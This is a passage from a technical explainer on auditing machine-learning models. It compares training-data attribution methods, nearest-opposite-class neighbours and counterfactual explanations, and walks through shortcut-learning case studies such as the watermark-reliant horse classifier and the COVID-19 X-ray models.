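In the loan model, if we still ignore the Hessian but don't divide by the lengths of the gradients, T2 scores 0.0256 and T1 scores 0.0253. T2 scores slightly higher, although it resembles A much less, because samples that the model predicts badly have longer gradients, and the model gives T2 only a 73% chance of default, compared with 92% for T1. If T1 were mislabelled, its score would be negative and about 12 times as large, and it would also have large scores for many other loans.

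Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on six datasets of images, text and tables, and compared 14 ways of finding the most relevant training sample. They set three minimum requirements:

1. The ranking of training samples should change when random parameters replace the trained ones.
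2. The top training sample should belong to the class that the model predicted.
3. If a class contains subclasses, the top sample should come from the same subclass as the test case.

For the last test, they randomly sorted the original classes into two new ones and trained the model to tell only those two apart. Frogs and trucks might end up in the same class, but the best match for a frog should still be a frog. These are some of the average results:

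| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | no | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Influence function | yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence | yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient product without normalisation | yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out that if all classes were equally common, a random choice would score one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for ten classes. Influence functions scored higher, but not by a reassuring margin. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training samples with extremely large gradients, which the method selected repeatedly, regardless of the test case. Relative influence, which adjusts for gradient size, did much better.

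Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. However, its near-perfect score on the same-class test is less impressive because its formula includes a factor that favours samples with the predicted label. In the loan model, this factor is p − y, which always has the same sign for two defaults and opposite signs for a default and a repaid loan. The subclass test is more informative because this factor alone scored only about as well as chance on it.

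Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests to check whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user, which isn't quite what an auditor needs. If a model calls a cat a dog because of one mislabelled cat in the training data, a good audit tool should return that cat, since a tool that always returns a sensible-looking dog would hide the cause. None of these tests involved people looking for a defect. Gradient cosine is a reasonable default for finding similar samples, and an influence function is worth running separately when the engineer suspects bad records.

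### Getting more varied examples

The training samples most relevant to a prediction can be repetitive. For one spam message, Nematov and colleagues found that the four most influential training messages were nearly identical to each other. A reader could see from them that similar messages had been spam, but could learn little about what separates spam from ordinary mail.

The AIDE method sorts influential training samples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label as the case being explained. This gives four groups with different uses. Samples that support the prediction and have the same label are the usual precedents. Samples that support it but have the other label show what the case would have to look like to be classified differently. AIDE discards samples with weak influence, then picks a few from each group that are influential, close to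 the case in the model's representation, and different from each other.

The grouping could help reveal that a model relies on a shared background. If a model recognises wolves by snow, the supporting wolves should have snow behind them and the supporting huskies should not. Opposing huskies may also have snow behind them, since they count against the rule that snow means wolf. An engineer who sees only the supporting wolves might think that wolves just live in snowy places. However, the selection depends on weights for influence, closeness and variety that the researchers chose by trial and error, so other weights could produce different examples.

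Sarvmaili and colleagues ran three older methods, including influence functions, on many test images and found that only 10% to 50% of the training examples the methods returned were unique. The same images kept reappearing, and which ones appeared depended mostly on the predicted class. The researchers also added slight noise to training images and checked whether each method could find the original. The older methods did so at most 10% of the time, while the researchers' own method, HD-Explain, did so more than 80% of the time.

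HD-Explain combines the similarity of two inputs with the similarity of the model's responses to small changes in them. For each training sample, it stores about as many numbers as the sample has features. This is around 3,000 for a 32-by-32 colour picture, compared with 11 million for a full ResNet-18 gradient.

The comparison makes HD-Explain look somewhat better than it is. Sarvmaili and colleagues had to restrict influence functions to the network's last layer to keep the computation manageable, and a simple pixel comparison would probably also find the original of a slightly noisy image. HD-Explain did worse when they mirrored the images, because the pixels no longer lined up with those of the originals. But the result is still a good reason not to rely on influence functions to find duplicates.

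### Which part of which training image?

Finding a similar training image doesn't reveal what makes it similar. If the nearest training image shows a sheep in a field beside a fence, the model may be responding to the sheep, the field or the fence. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore ask which part of which training image mattered.

One method combines two tools that engineers usually apply separately. It first computes the gradient cosine between a test image and each training image. For a training image with a high or low score, it then measures how the score would change if each of that image's pixels changed slightly. The result is a heatmap on the training image, averaged over about 50 slightly altered copies to reduce noise. The map also depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a dog and a person, it highlighted the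 dog when the test image showed a dog, and the person when the test image showed a person.

The idea is easy to check on the loan model. The top half of the cosine formula, apart from the factors p − y, multiplies the values of the two loans feature by feature and adds up the products:

| Training loan | Debt | Missed payments | Collections code | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
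| T2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

T1 supports the prediction for A partly because of its debt and missed payments. For T2, only the collections code counts towards the match, and debt counts against it.

To test the method on a known shortcut, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network relied on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. When the researchers applied GradCAM to one of these mistakes, the heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep and couldn't have highlighted the red square, because the test image didn't contain one.

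The most influential training images revealed the cause. They were sheep with the red square, and the new heatmaps highlighted the square more than the animal. Searching the training data has an advantage over feature attribution, which can only score what is present in the input. If a model makes a mistake because a shortcut it relies on is missing, a heatmap of that input may show nothing suspicious.

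In a second experiment, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog training images and tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the proportion of dogs with the patch rose, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and a larger share of the most important training pixels fell inside the patch. This is evidence that the maps follow what the network has learned. The experiment lacks the sheep test's main advantage, though, because these test images contained the patch, so an ordinary heatmap might also have found it.

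They also tested the maps without planting anything. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the network on the resulting image for one step. On average, this lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

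There is still little evidence that these heatmaps can find real defects. The sheep result rests on a few illustrated examples, and the second experiment used only five test images at each level. A red square is also much easier to recognise in a heatmap than a difference in lighting between two cameras. But an engineer who already has the gradients can produce the maps with fairly little extra work, and they are worth trying when the model makes unreasonable mistakes even though the neighbours look reasonable.

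### How far the methods reach in large language models

Until 2024, researchers who traced the outputs of large language models with billions of parameters back to the training text usually searched only a small part of that text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all of it for a model with 8 billion parameters. The text contained 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 365 million passages.

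Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage to 65,536 numbers and saves it for reuse in every later query. It also scales down components that are large for almost every example and divides each gradient by its length. Searching everything is a much harder test than searching a sample. On a scale where 1 means that the top result always states the fact, an older method called TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences to search. Chang and colleagues attribute this largely to the type of gradient TRAK uses and its lack of normalisation.

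By 2026, software could handle much larger models, though not with full training sets. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 graphics processors. Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. For smaller models, they compared the scores with what actually changed when they removed a sequence and repeated the training without it. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the best average rank correlation between the scores and the actual effects was 0.845. That is a strong correlation, but the model was being trained further on only 512 sequences, so each one mattered far more than a single passage does among hundreds of millions.

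Nobody has shown similar accuracy for the full training of a leading model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes its own way of tracing outputs to data, but explicitly makes no claim to estimate causal influence at the scale of trillions of tokens. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the problem open. Their method adjusts the model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, then checks which training samples the model now predicts better or worse.

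### What the search returns

The training passages that most influence a model's factual answer often don't state the fact. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model. To measure that effect, they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and checked how much more likely the correct answer became. Many of the influential passages reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer follows a certain phrase. Influential passages and passages that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

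Sindlinger and colleagues tested the results by training small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They examined only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned only one. Some of that 66% may well have helped, since a model can guess a capital partly from how often it has seen the city's name.

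Other results came from the method itself. Of the top sentences, 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as a city name followed by a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Dividing by gradient length therefore removes the outliers that troubled the insurer, but it can also move such fragments up the ranking.

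Results for grammar varied widely. In the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten examples with the highest influence scores contained the same construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for words such as "himself". Influence scores did better on those words in models trained on less text, and a keyword search found the right examples every time. The experiments used one training run per model and no model larger than GPT-2 medium, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

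*Concept Influence* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is that ordinary influence scores depend too much on how a prompt is phrased. The paper instead measures how training data influences a model's internal signal for a chosen concept, rather than its exact output. This could suit an audit, but the engineer has to choose the concept in advance.

The best tool for debugging a language model depends on the fault. If the model repeats a false statement, it makes sense to start with a keyword search, because the training text may contain the statement word for word. If the model has learned an odd habit that no single passage states, gradient methods are more useful. They are also far easier to use on the data from a final round of training than on the original text. The final round may have only a few thousand examples, while many companies that adapt someone else's model have never seen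 the original text.

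## What does the nearest training point of the opposite class reveal?

To find where the model starts to treat similar cases differently, the engineer compares her case feature by feature with the nearest training point of the opposite class, also called its nearest unlike neighbour. If the model gives the two cases different predictions, at least one of the features in which they differ must be responsible, so a close pair leaves her with only a few features to check.

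### Recorded class or predicted class?

In the label version of this check, the engineer looks for the nearest training point whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction for her case. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. In the prediction version, she looks for the nearest point that the model classifies differently. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free Google program that works this way. When the engineer selects a case, the program highlights the most similar case that the model puts in another class. It searches whatever data she has loaded, so she should load the training set for this check.

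For loan A, both versions return T3:

| | Debt | Missed payments | Collections code | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | default |
| T3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | repaid |

T3's borrower has missed more payments than A's, yet the model predicts that T3's borrower will repay. The loans differ only in missed payments and the collections code. Removing A's collections code flips the prediction, as before. Changing only A's missed payments to T3's value raises the score to 2.5, and the model still predicts default, so the code alone accounts for the different predictions.

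The two versions can disagree when a label is wrong. This table keeps the model fixed and changes one training record at a time:

| Training records | Label version returns | Prediction version returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | T3 | T3 |
| T1 recorded as repaid | T1 | T3 |
| T3 recorded as default | T4 | T3 |

In the second row, the label version finds the possible labelling error, as a search for similar samples would. But T1 can't help explain A's prediction, because the model predicts default for both. The prediction version still leads to the collections code but doesn't reveal the possible labelling error.

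Whenever the two versions return different points, the nearer one is a training point whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction. It therefore makes sense to run both versions and look closely at any cases where they disagree.

### A surprising difference in census data

Wexler and colleagues applied the check to a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The network gave one person a score of 0.336 and predicted an income below $50,000. The most similar person predicted to earn at least $50,000 was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains, whereas the first person had gains of $3,411. It seems odd that the network predicted a higher income for the person without capital gains, especially since raising the first person's gains to $20,000 increased their score to 0.991.

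A plot of the score against capital gains explained the pattern. The network had learned that large gains indicate a high income and small gains indicate a lower income. A gain of zero, which about 90% of people had, indicated neither. To check whether this reflects real incomes, an engineer would have to compare the recorded incomes of people with small gains with those of people with none.

The paper also describes two bugs that staff at a large technology company found with the tool. One had stopped a deployed model from receiving a feature, and the other had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The staff found them by editing values and plotting results, so these finds don't show that the nearest-neighbour check works.

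### What counts as near?

T3 is the nearest repaid loan to A on any scale, because no other repaid loan is closer to A in any feature. In real data, the nearest point usually depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed three payments. One accepted applicant earns $41,000 and has missed none, and another earns $45,000 and has missed three. In raw numbers, the first is nearer. But if the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, dividing each difference by its feature's standard deviation and adding the results gives distances of 3.05 and 0.25, so the second is nearer. An engineer who compared the refused applicant with the first would suspect missed payments, but one who used the second would suspect income.

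Researchers scale features in different ways. The What-If Tool divides each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) divides by the feature's range, so one borrower with an income of $10 million can make ordinary differences in income shrink almost to zero. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes a third formula, which divides by the median distance from the median. This is less sensitive to outliers, but it fails when more than half of the values are identical, as with the collections code or capital gains in the census data, because the median distance is then zero.

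The distance measure also needs a rule for categorical features. If two cases have different values, the What-If Tool sets the distance for that feature to the probability that two random cases share a value. With 100 equally common bank branches, a different branch adds only 0.01. Most neighbours will then come from another branch, and the engineer may suspect without good reason that the model relies on the branch. Brughmans and colleagues count any mismatch as 1, as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes. Neighbours found with this rule will tend to come from the same branch, which could hide a model's reliance on it.

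The result also depends on how the differences are combined. Suppose one candidate differs from the case by two standard deviations in a single feature, and another by 0.6 in each of four features. The first is nearer if the differences are added (2 against 2.4), but the second is nearer by straight-line distance (2 against 1.2). The What-If Tool adds the differences by default, which suits an audit because it tends to favour neighbours with fewer differences. According to its *Find a Counterfactual* page, users can also choose straight-line distance or, in a notebook, supply their own formula. An engineer who gets a surprising neighbour can try a second measure before drawing conclusions.

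### What a distant neighbour means

When the nearest opposite-class point is far away, the two classes may be well separated in that region, with many training samples of the predicted class close by, or the training data may contain hardly anything like this case. Comparing this distance with the distance to the nearest sample of the predicted class helps tell the two situations apart. Loan A has a close neighbour in each class. If both were five units away, the model would be extrapolating, and neither neighbour would help much to explain its prediction.

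Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction by estimating two kinds of uncertainty, one from a lack of training data and one from overlapping classes. When data are lacking, they propose reporting that instead of giving the usual explanations. Where classes overlap, they recommend showing the nearest opposite-class point, and their experiments confirm that this point tends to be closer there than elsewhere. In other cases, they recommend feature attributions.

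*Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a method for data recorded over time, such as sensor readings, that can also give no answer. It accepts a neighbour only if the model's confidence in that neighbour's class is above a chosen threshold, and it stops the search if no candidate qualifies. Knowing that no neighbour qualified is more useful to an engineer than seeing a remote one that looks like an explanation.

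A close opposite-class point, however, doesn't prove that the model had much training data in that region, so scarcity of data needs a separate check. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measured how far images were from the other classes in a network's internal representation, relative to their distance from the average training image. Images unlike the training data tended to be closer to the other classes. For a network trained on small photographs in 100 classes, this measure separated them from familiar images with an average AUROC of 97.05%. On a similar dataset with ten classes, the same version reached 91.26%, and some older methods did better.

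### How often do real pairs differ in only a few features?

Keane and Smyth give an example of why the number of differences matters. An 80-kilogram man who drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit for driving. A man with the same details who drank over an hour and a half is under it, which makes the role of time obvious. A woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal is also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, any of which could be the reason.

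Keane and Smyth measured how common the first kind of pair is by comparing cases across class boundaries in 20 widely used datasets. They called a pair good if its two cases differed in at most two features. Good pairs made up less than 1% of the total in every dataset except the blood alcohol data, where they made up 1.5%. In a German credit dataset that describes 914 borrowers by 20 features, good pairs rounded to 0% of about 177,000 pairs, nearly all of which differed in more than four features.

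Good pairs are rare partly because Keane and Smyth counted even incomes a dollar apart as different, though they found that good pairs usually remained very rare when they ignored differences of up to 1%. More importantly, the engineer needs only one good neighbour for her case, not a high proportion of good pairs. In the blood alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is 285,000, or an average of about 61 good neighbours for each of the 9,291 cases. In the credit data, many borrowers cannot have even one.

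The more features differ between two points, the easier it is to blame the wrong one. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an accepted loan applicant who is close to the refused one, but not the closest possible, and who also differs in gender. Gender then looks like a cause of the decision even if the model ignores it. Missed payments are misleading in the same way when A is compared with T3.

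### Copying values until the prediction flips

Brughmans and colleagues' algorithm, NICE, narrows the list of suspects by turning the case into its neighbour one feature at a time:

1. It finds the nearest training point that the model puts in the other class and classifies correctly.
2. It lists the features in which the case and this neighbour differ.
3. For each of these features, it makes a copy of the case with only that value replaced by the neighbour's.
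4. It runs the model on every copy and keeps the best one. In the simplest version, this is the copy whose score moves furthest towards the other class.
5. If the prediction has flipped, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 3, starting from the copy it kept and using the remaining features.

The search always succeeds if it has a neighbour to start from, because copying every value produces the neighbour itself. If the pair differs in 20 features, the search needs at most 210 runs of the model. For loan A, it separately tries copying T3's missed payments, which gives a score of 2.5, and T3's collections code, which gives −0.75. It keeps the second change and stops after one round.

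In the census data, Brughmans and colleagues explain a low-income prediction for a 52-year-old woman who worked 60 hours a week and had no capital gains. Her nearest neighbour with a predicted high income was 54, worked 50 hours a week and had gains of $5,178. Changing only the woman's capital gains to that amount was enough to flip her prediction. A version of the algorithm designed to produce combinations that resemble the training data also changed her age to 54.

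Because the algorithm never undoes a change, it can copy a value that proves unnecessary. For example, a loan file might have two identical collections codes, and the model might add three points if either is present. Removing only one code doesn't change the score, so the algorithm may copy a slightly lower debt first and then the two codes, even if removing both codes would have flipped the prediction without the debt change. The engineer can find unnecessary changes by restoring each original value in turn and checking whether the prediction stays flipped.

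NICE's first step requires a correctly classified neighbour. This avoids regions where the model is unreliable, but those may be the regions an auditor most wants to see. If the lender had recorded T3 as a default, NICE would skip it and start from T4. It would still end with the collections code, but the engineer would not see that the model's prediction for T3 differs from the recorded outcome.

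The method also needs features that are meaningful individually. Brughmans and colleagues note that an image has too many pixels to test one at a time and suggest grouping them into meaningful sections. The 2025 method for time series copies a short stretch of the neighbour's readings and lengthens it until the model's confidence in the new class is high enough.

### Real neighbours and generated counterfactuals

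NICE's edited case is a counterfactual explanation. Other methods generate one without starting from a real neighbour. Keane and Smyth give the best-known formula, from Wachter and colleagues, which searches for a new input x′ that makes this sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the new input, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The weight λ controls how much reaching the desired output matters compared with staying close to x.

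A generated point can be closer than any real one, but it may not be possible in reality. The loan model is simple enough to find the closest point exactly:

| Point | Debt | Missed payments | Collections code | Distance from A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest point, any values allowed | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0 |
| A with T3's collections code | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| T3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.12 | −0.5 |

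The first point lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the prediction changes from default to repaid, and the direction from A to it shows which features the model responds to most. But its collections code is 0.29, which no real loan can have. T3 is a real loan, but it lies beyond the boundary and differs from A in an irrelevant way. The middle row is a compromise between the two. Its combination of values is plausible here, although NICE can create combinations that never occur.

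Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, separate generated examples that use only values found in the data from those that may contain values absent from it, such as 2.32 bedrooms for a house. Their method finds a similar case that has a good opposite-class neighbour and applies the same kind of difference to the case in question. With enough such pairs, it found a counterfactual with at most two differences for more than 80% of test cases in each of ten datasets.

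Brughmans and colleagues compared real and generated counterfactuals on 40 datasets. Unedited neighbours were among the most plausible by several measures, while the edited versions were closer and changed fewer features. They also checked whether a random forest trained on the same data would give a neural network's counterfactuals the same new prediction. It did for 94.3% of the unedited neighbours, but for only 68.3% of the counterfactuals with the fewest changes. This suggests that a real neighbour reflects the data as well as the model, while an edited case depends more on one particular model's decision boundary. An engineer auditing that model needs this detail, but shouldn't assume it will hold for the next model.

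### When is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

The search for a counterfactual can also produce an adversarial example, an input altered just enough to make a model misclassify it. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derive limits on the distance between their results. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and argue that they differ in what the features mean to people. For example, a reader can make sense of a change in income but not of small changes to thousands of pixels.

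Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also points out that the training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images and that different classes are far apart. The model is therefore likely to be unreliable on the closest image with a different prediction.

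Misclassification can be useful in an audit. Freiesleben imagines a bank whose loan application asks about pets, and an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more than she has. Her ability to repay hasn't changed, so the model is relying on a feature it shouldn't. Deleting the collections code from loan A can expose a similar defect. If the borrower is going to default anyway, the altered loan is misclassified, and the engineer can trace the error to the model's reliance on that code. Altering scattered pixels also exposes a weakness, but doesn't show her which feature to investigate.

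Researchers who generate counterfactual images therefore try to change one recognisable thing at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a smile classifier. If the generated image changes something other than the smile and the prediction still flips, the model may have learned a shortcut. The study also recommends several different counterfactuals for each image, since one may miss other features the model relies on.

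### How much does one counterfactual tell the engineer?

There may be many equally close ways to flip a prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features, for 3,755 predictions by models made of decision trees. Where the search finished within five minutes, the median number of counterfactuals per prediction was 19 and the largest was 17,697. A method that returns only one counterfactual could easily miss a suspicious one.

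Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that cover more than one point. Each one lists which features to change and which to hold fixed, and guarantees the new prediction whatever values the other features take. For the tree models, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven fixed. In the loan model, no feature needs to be held fixed as long as debt and missed payments stay within their training range, because without a collections code even the highest values of both give a score of −0.5. So the engineer knows that the model never predicts default for a loan within that range without the code, which she could not have concluded from T3 alone.

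Counterfactuals can also change when accuracy barely does. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to networks' internal representations that would flip their predictions. Two digit classifiers differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but the search's success rate was 65 points higher for one than for the other. That comparison is hard to interpret because the search radius was the same for both networks, while their representations may have been on different scales. A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the representation fixed and retraining only the final layer from different random starting points. Success rates still varied substantially, while accuracy stayed fairly stable.

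Gemou and colleagues also distinguish flips that end near real examples of the new class from flips that end where there are few. The distance to the boundary and the distance to those examples both helped predict whether a search would succeed. An engineer who uses a generated counterfactual should therefore look up the real training point nearest to it, and repeat the search after any retraining, even if the test score has not changed.

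## How is an odd explanation turned into a confirmed defect and a repair?

Feature attributions, similar samples and the nearest opposite-class loan all lead to the same field in the loan file, the collections code. That is a good reason to suspect the code, but the engineer shouldn't change the model yet. An explanation can look odd because the method misreports the model, or because the model has found a real pattern that the expert hadn't thought of. To rule these out, she has to change something and see what happens. The work usually goes in this order:

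1. She notices something odd in an explanation.
2. She writes down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, including what she expects the predictions to do.
3. She changes the suspected signal and leaves everything else alone.
4. She measures how far the predictions move, and compares this with the effect of a similar change that shouldn't matter.
5. She finds out how the signal got into the data.
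6. She repairs the data or the model.
7. She repeats the test on the repaired model and computes new explanations, in case it has switched to another signal.

The second step needs a hypothesis that a test could disprove, such as that the model recognises defaults only by the collections code and will miss them when the code is blank. "The model relies on the wrong things" is too vague, since almost any result would fit it.

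### Testing the collections code

Because the code is always blank when someone applies for a loan, setting x3 to 0 in every row shows how the model would behave in use:

| Training loan | Recorded outcome | f with the code | f with x3 = 0 | Prediction with x3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | default | 2.5 | −0.5 | repaid |
| T2 | default | 1.0 | −2.0 | repaid |
| T3 | repaid | −0.5 | −0.5 | repaid |
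| T4 | repaid | −1.75 | −1.75 | repaid |
| T5 | repaid | −2.0 | −2.0 | repaid |
| T6 | repaid | −2.25 | −2.25 | repaid |

Accuracy falls from 6 of 6 to 4 of 6, and the model misses both defaults. Even that score overstates the model's skill, because a rule that predicted repayment for everyone would also get 4 of 6. For comparison, the engineer can set debt to its average of 0 in every row, then do the same with missed payments. Neither change alters any prediction.

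The test confirms that the model depends on the code, but not that this is a fault. Blanking a legitimate predictor could lower accuracy just as much. Depending on the code is a defect because of when the lender records it.

The likely cause is that somebody built the training table from loan records as they stood after the loans had ended. The best repair is to rebuild the table from the values on file on the day of each decision. The code would then be blank for all six loans, and no model could learn from it.

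The repaired model will not score 6 of 6 again. T1 has the same debt and missed payments as T3, and T2 has the same as T5, but in each pair one borrower defaulted and the other repaid. A model that uses only these two features must give both loans in a pair the same prediction, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its highest possible score is therefore 4 of 6, however the engineer retrains it. To catch more defaults without extra false alarms, the lender needs other information available before the loan decision. The lender loses nothing from the lower score, because the model could never have reached 6 of 6 on new applications.

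### A classifier that recognised horses by a tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in each part of a picture. The other was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They recognised horses about equally well. Average precision, which is high when pictures of horses rank above other pictures, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the neural network.

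The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through its layers to the pixels. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About 20% of the horse photographs had similar tags. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from an automatic search of Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. Nobody had noticed the watermarks when setting up the benchmark.

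The researchers edited pictures to test whether the tag highlighted in the heatmap decided the prediction. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a sports car in a meadow as a horse after they added a tag to the picture. It therefore needed the tag to recognise that particular horse photograph, and a tag could be enough for it to predict a horse when there was none.

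These edits covered individual pictures, so they don't show how well the classifier would do if every tag were removed. About four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. To see what else the classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps automatically by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. They found that the classifier used four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. Removing the tags would therefore only partly repair the classifier, which could still mistake a hurdle for evidence of a horse.

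The same grouping exposed a fault in the neural network. To make the pictures square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it. This time the fault came from the researchers' own data preparation, so checking the original photographs would not have revealed it.

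### COVID-19 models that failed at other hospitals

In 2020, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what the networks learned. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites. The negative cases came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

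The first sign of a problem was that the networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons before concluding that the networks relied on shortcuts. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had nothing visible on their X-rays, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

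The researchers then used heatmaps to find out which shortcuts the networks had learned. The lungs stood out in some X-rays, but so did arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. In positive X-rays, the shoulders also stood out near the upper corners. To test the markers and the shoulders, the researchers edited images and measured the change in the predicted odds of COVID-19. They compared each edit with 1,000 edits that used random patches of the same size:

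| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a negative image's marker on a positive image | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Put a positive image's marker on a negative image | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

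Like random deletions, the random patches distinguish a response to the marker from a response to damage. The figures come from single images, so their exact sizes are weak evidence.

The explanations also revealed shortcuts that the test at new hospitals could not detect, because these shortcuts work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in images from new hospitals, networks could still identify a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets. A model using such signals could pass an external test without recognising the disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

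An engineer can also measure how well the suspected signal predicts the outcome by itself. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on one system's images and 0.733 on the other's. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave 0.861 on the pooled images. This suggests that much of the high pooled score came from telling the hospital systems apart. The network scored 0.815 on images from an outside hospital in Indiana.

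### Why the X-ray models needed new data

Engineers can sometimes weaken a shortcut by training a network to ignore which source an image came from. This fails when all the positive cases come from one source and all the negatives from another, because a network that cannot distinguish the sources cannot separate the diagnoses either. Deleting the images from one source also fails, because it removes a whole class.

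The remaining option is to collect better data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek told the magazine that better data had made a sizeable difference, while the network's design had made little difference.

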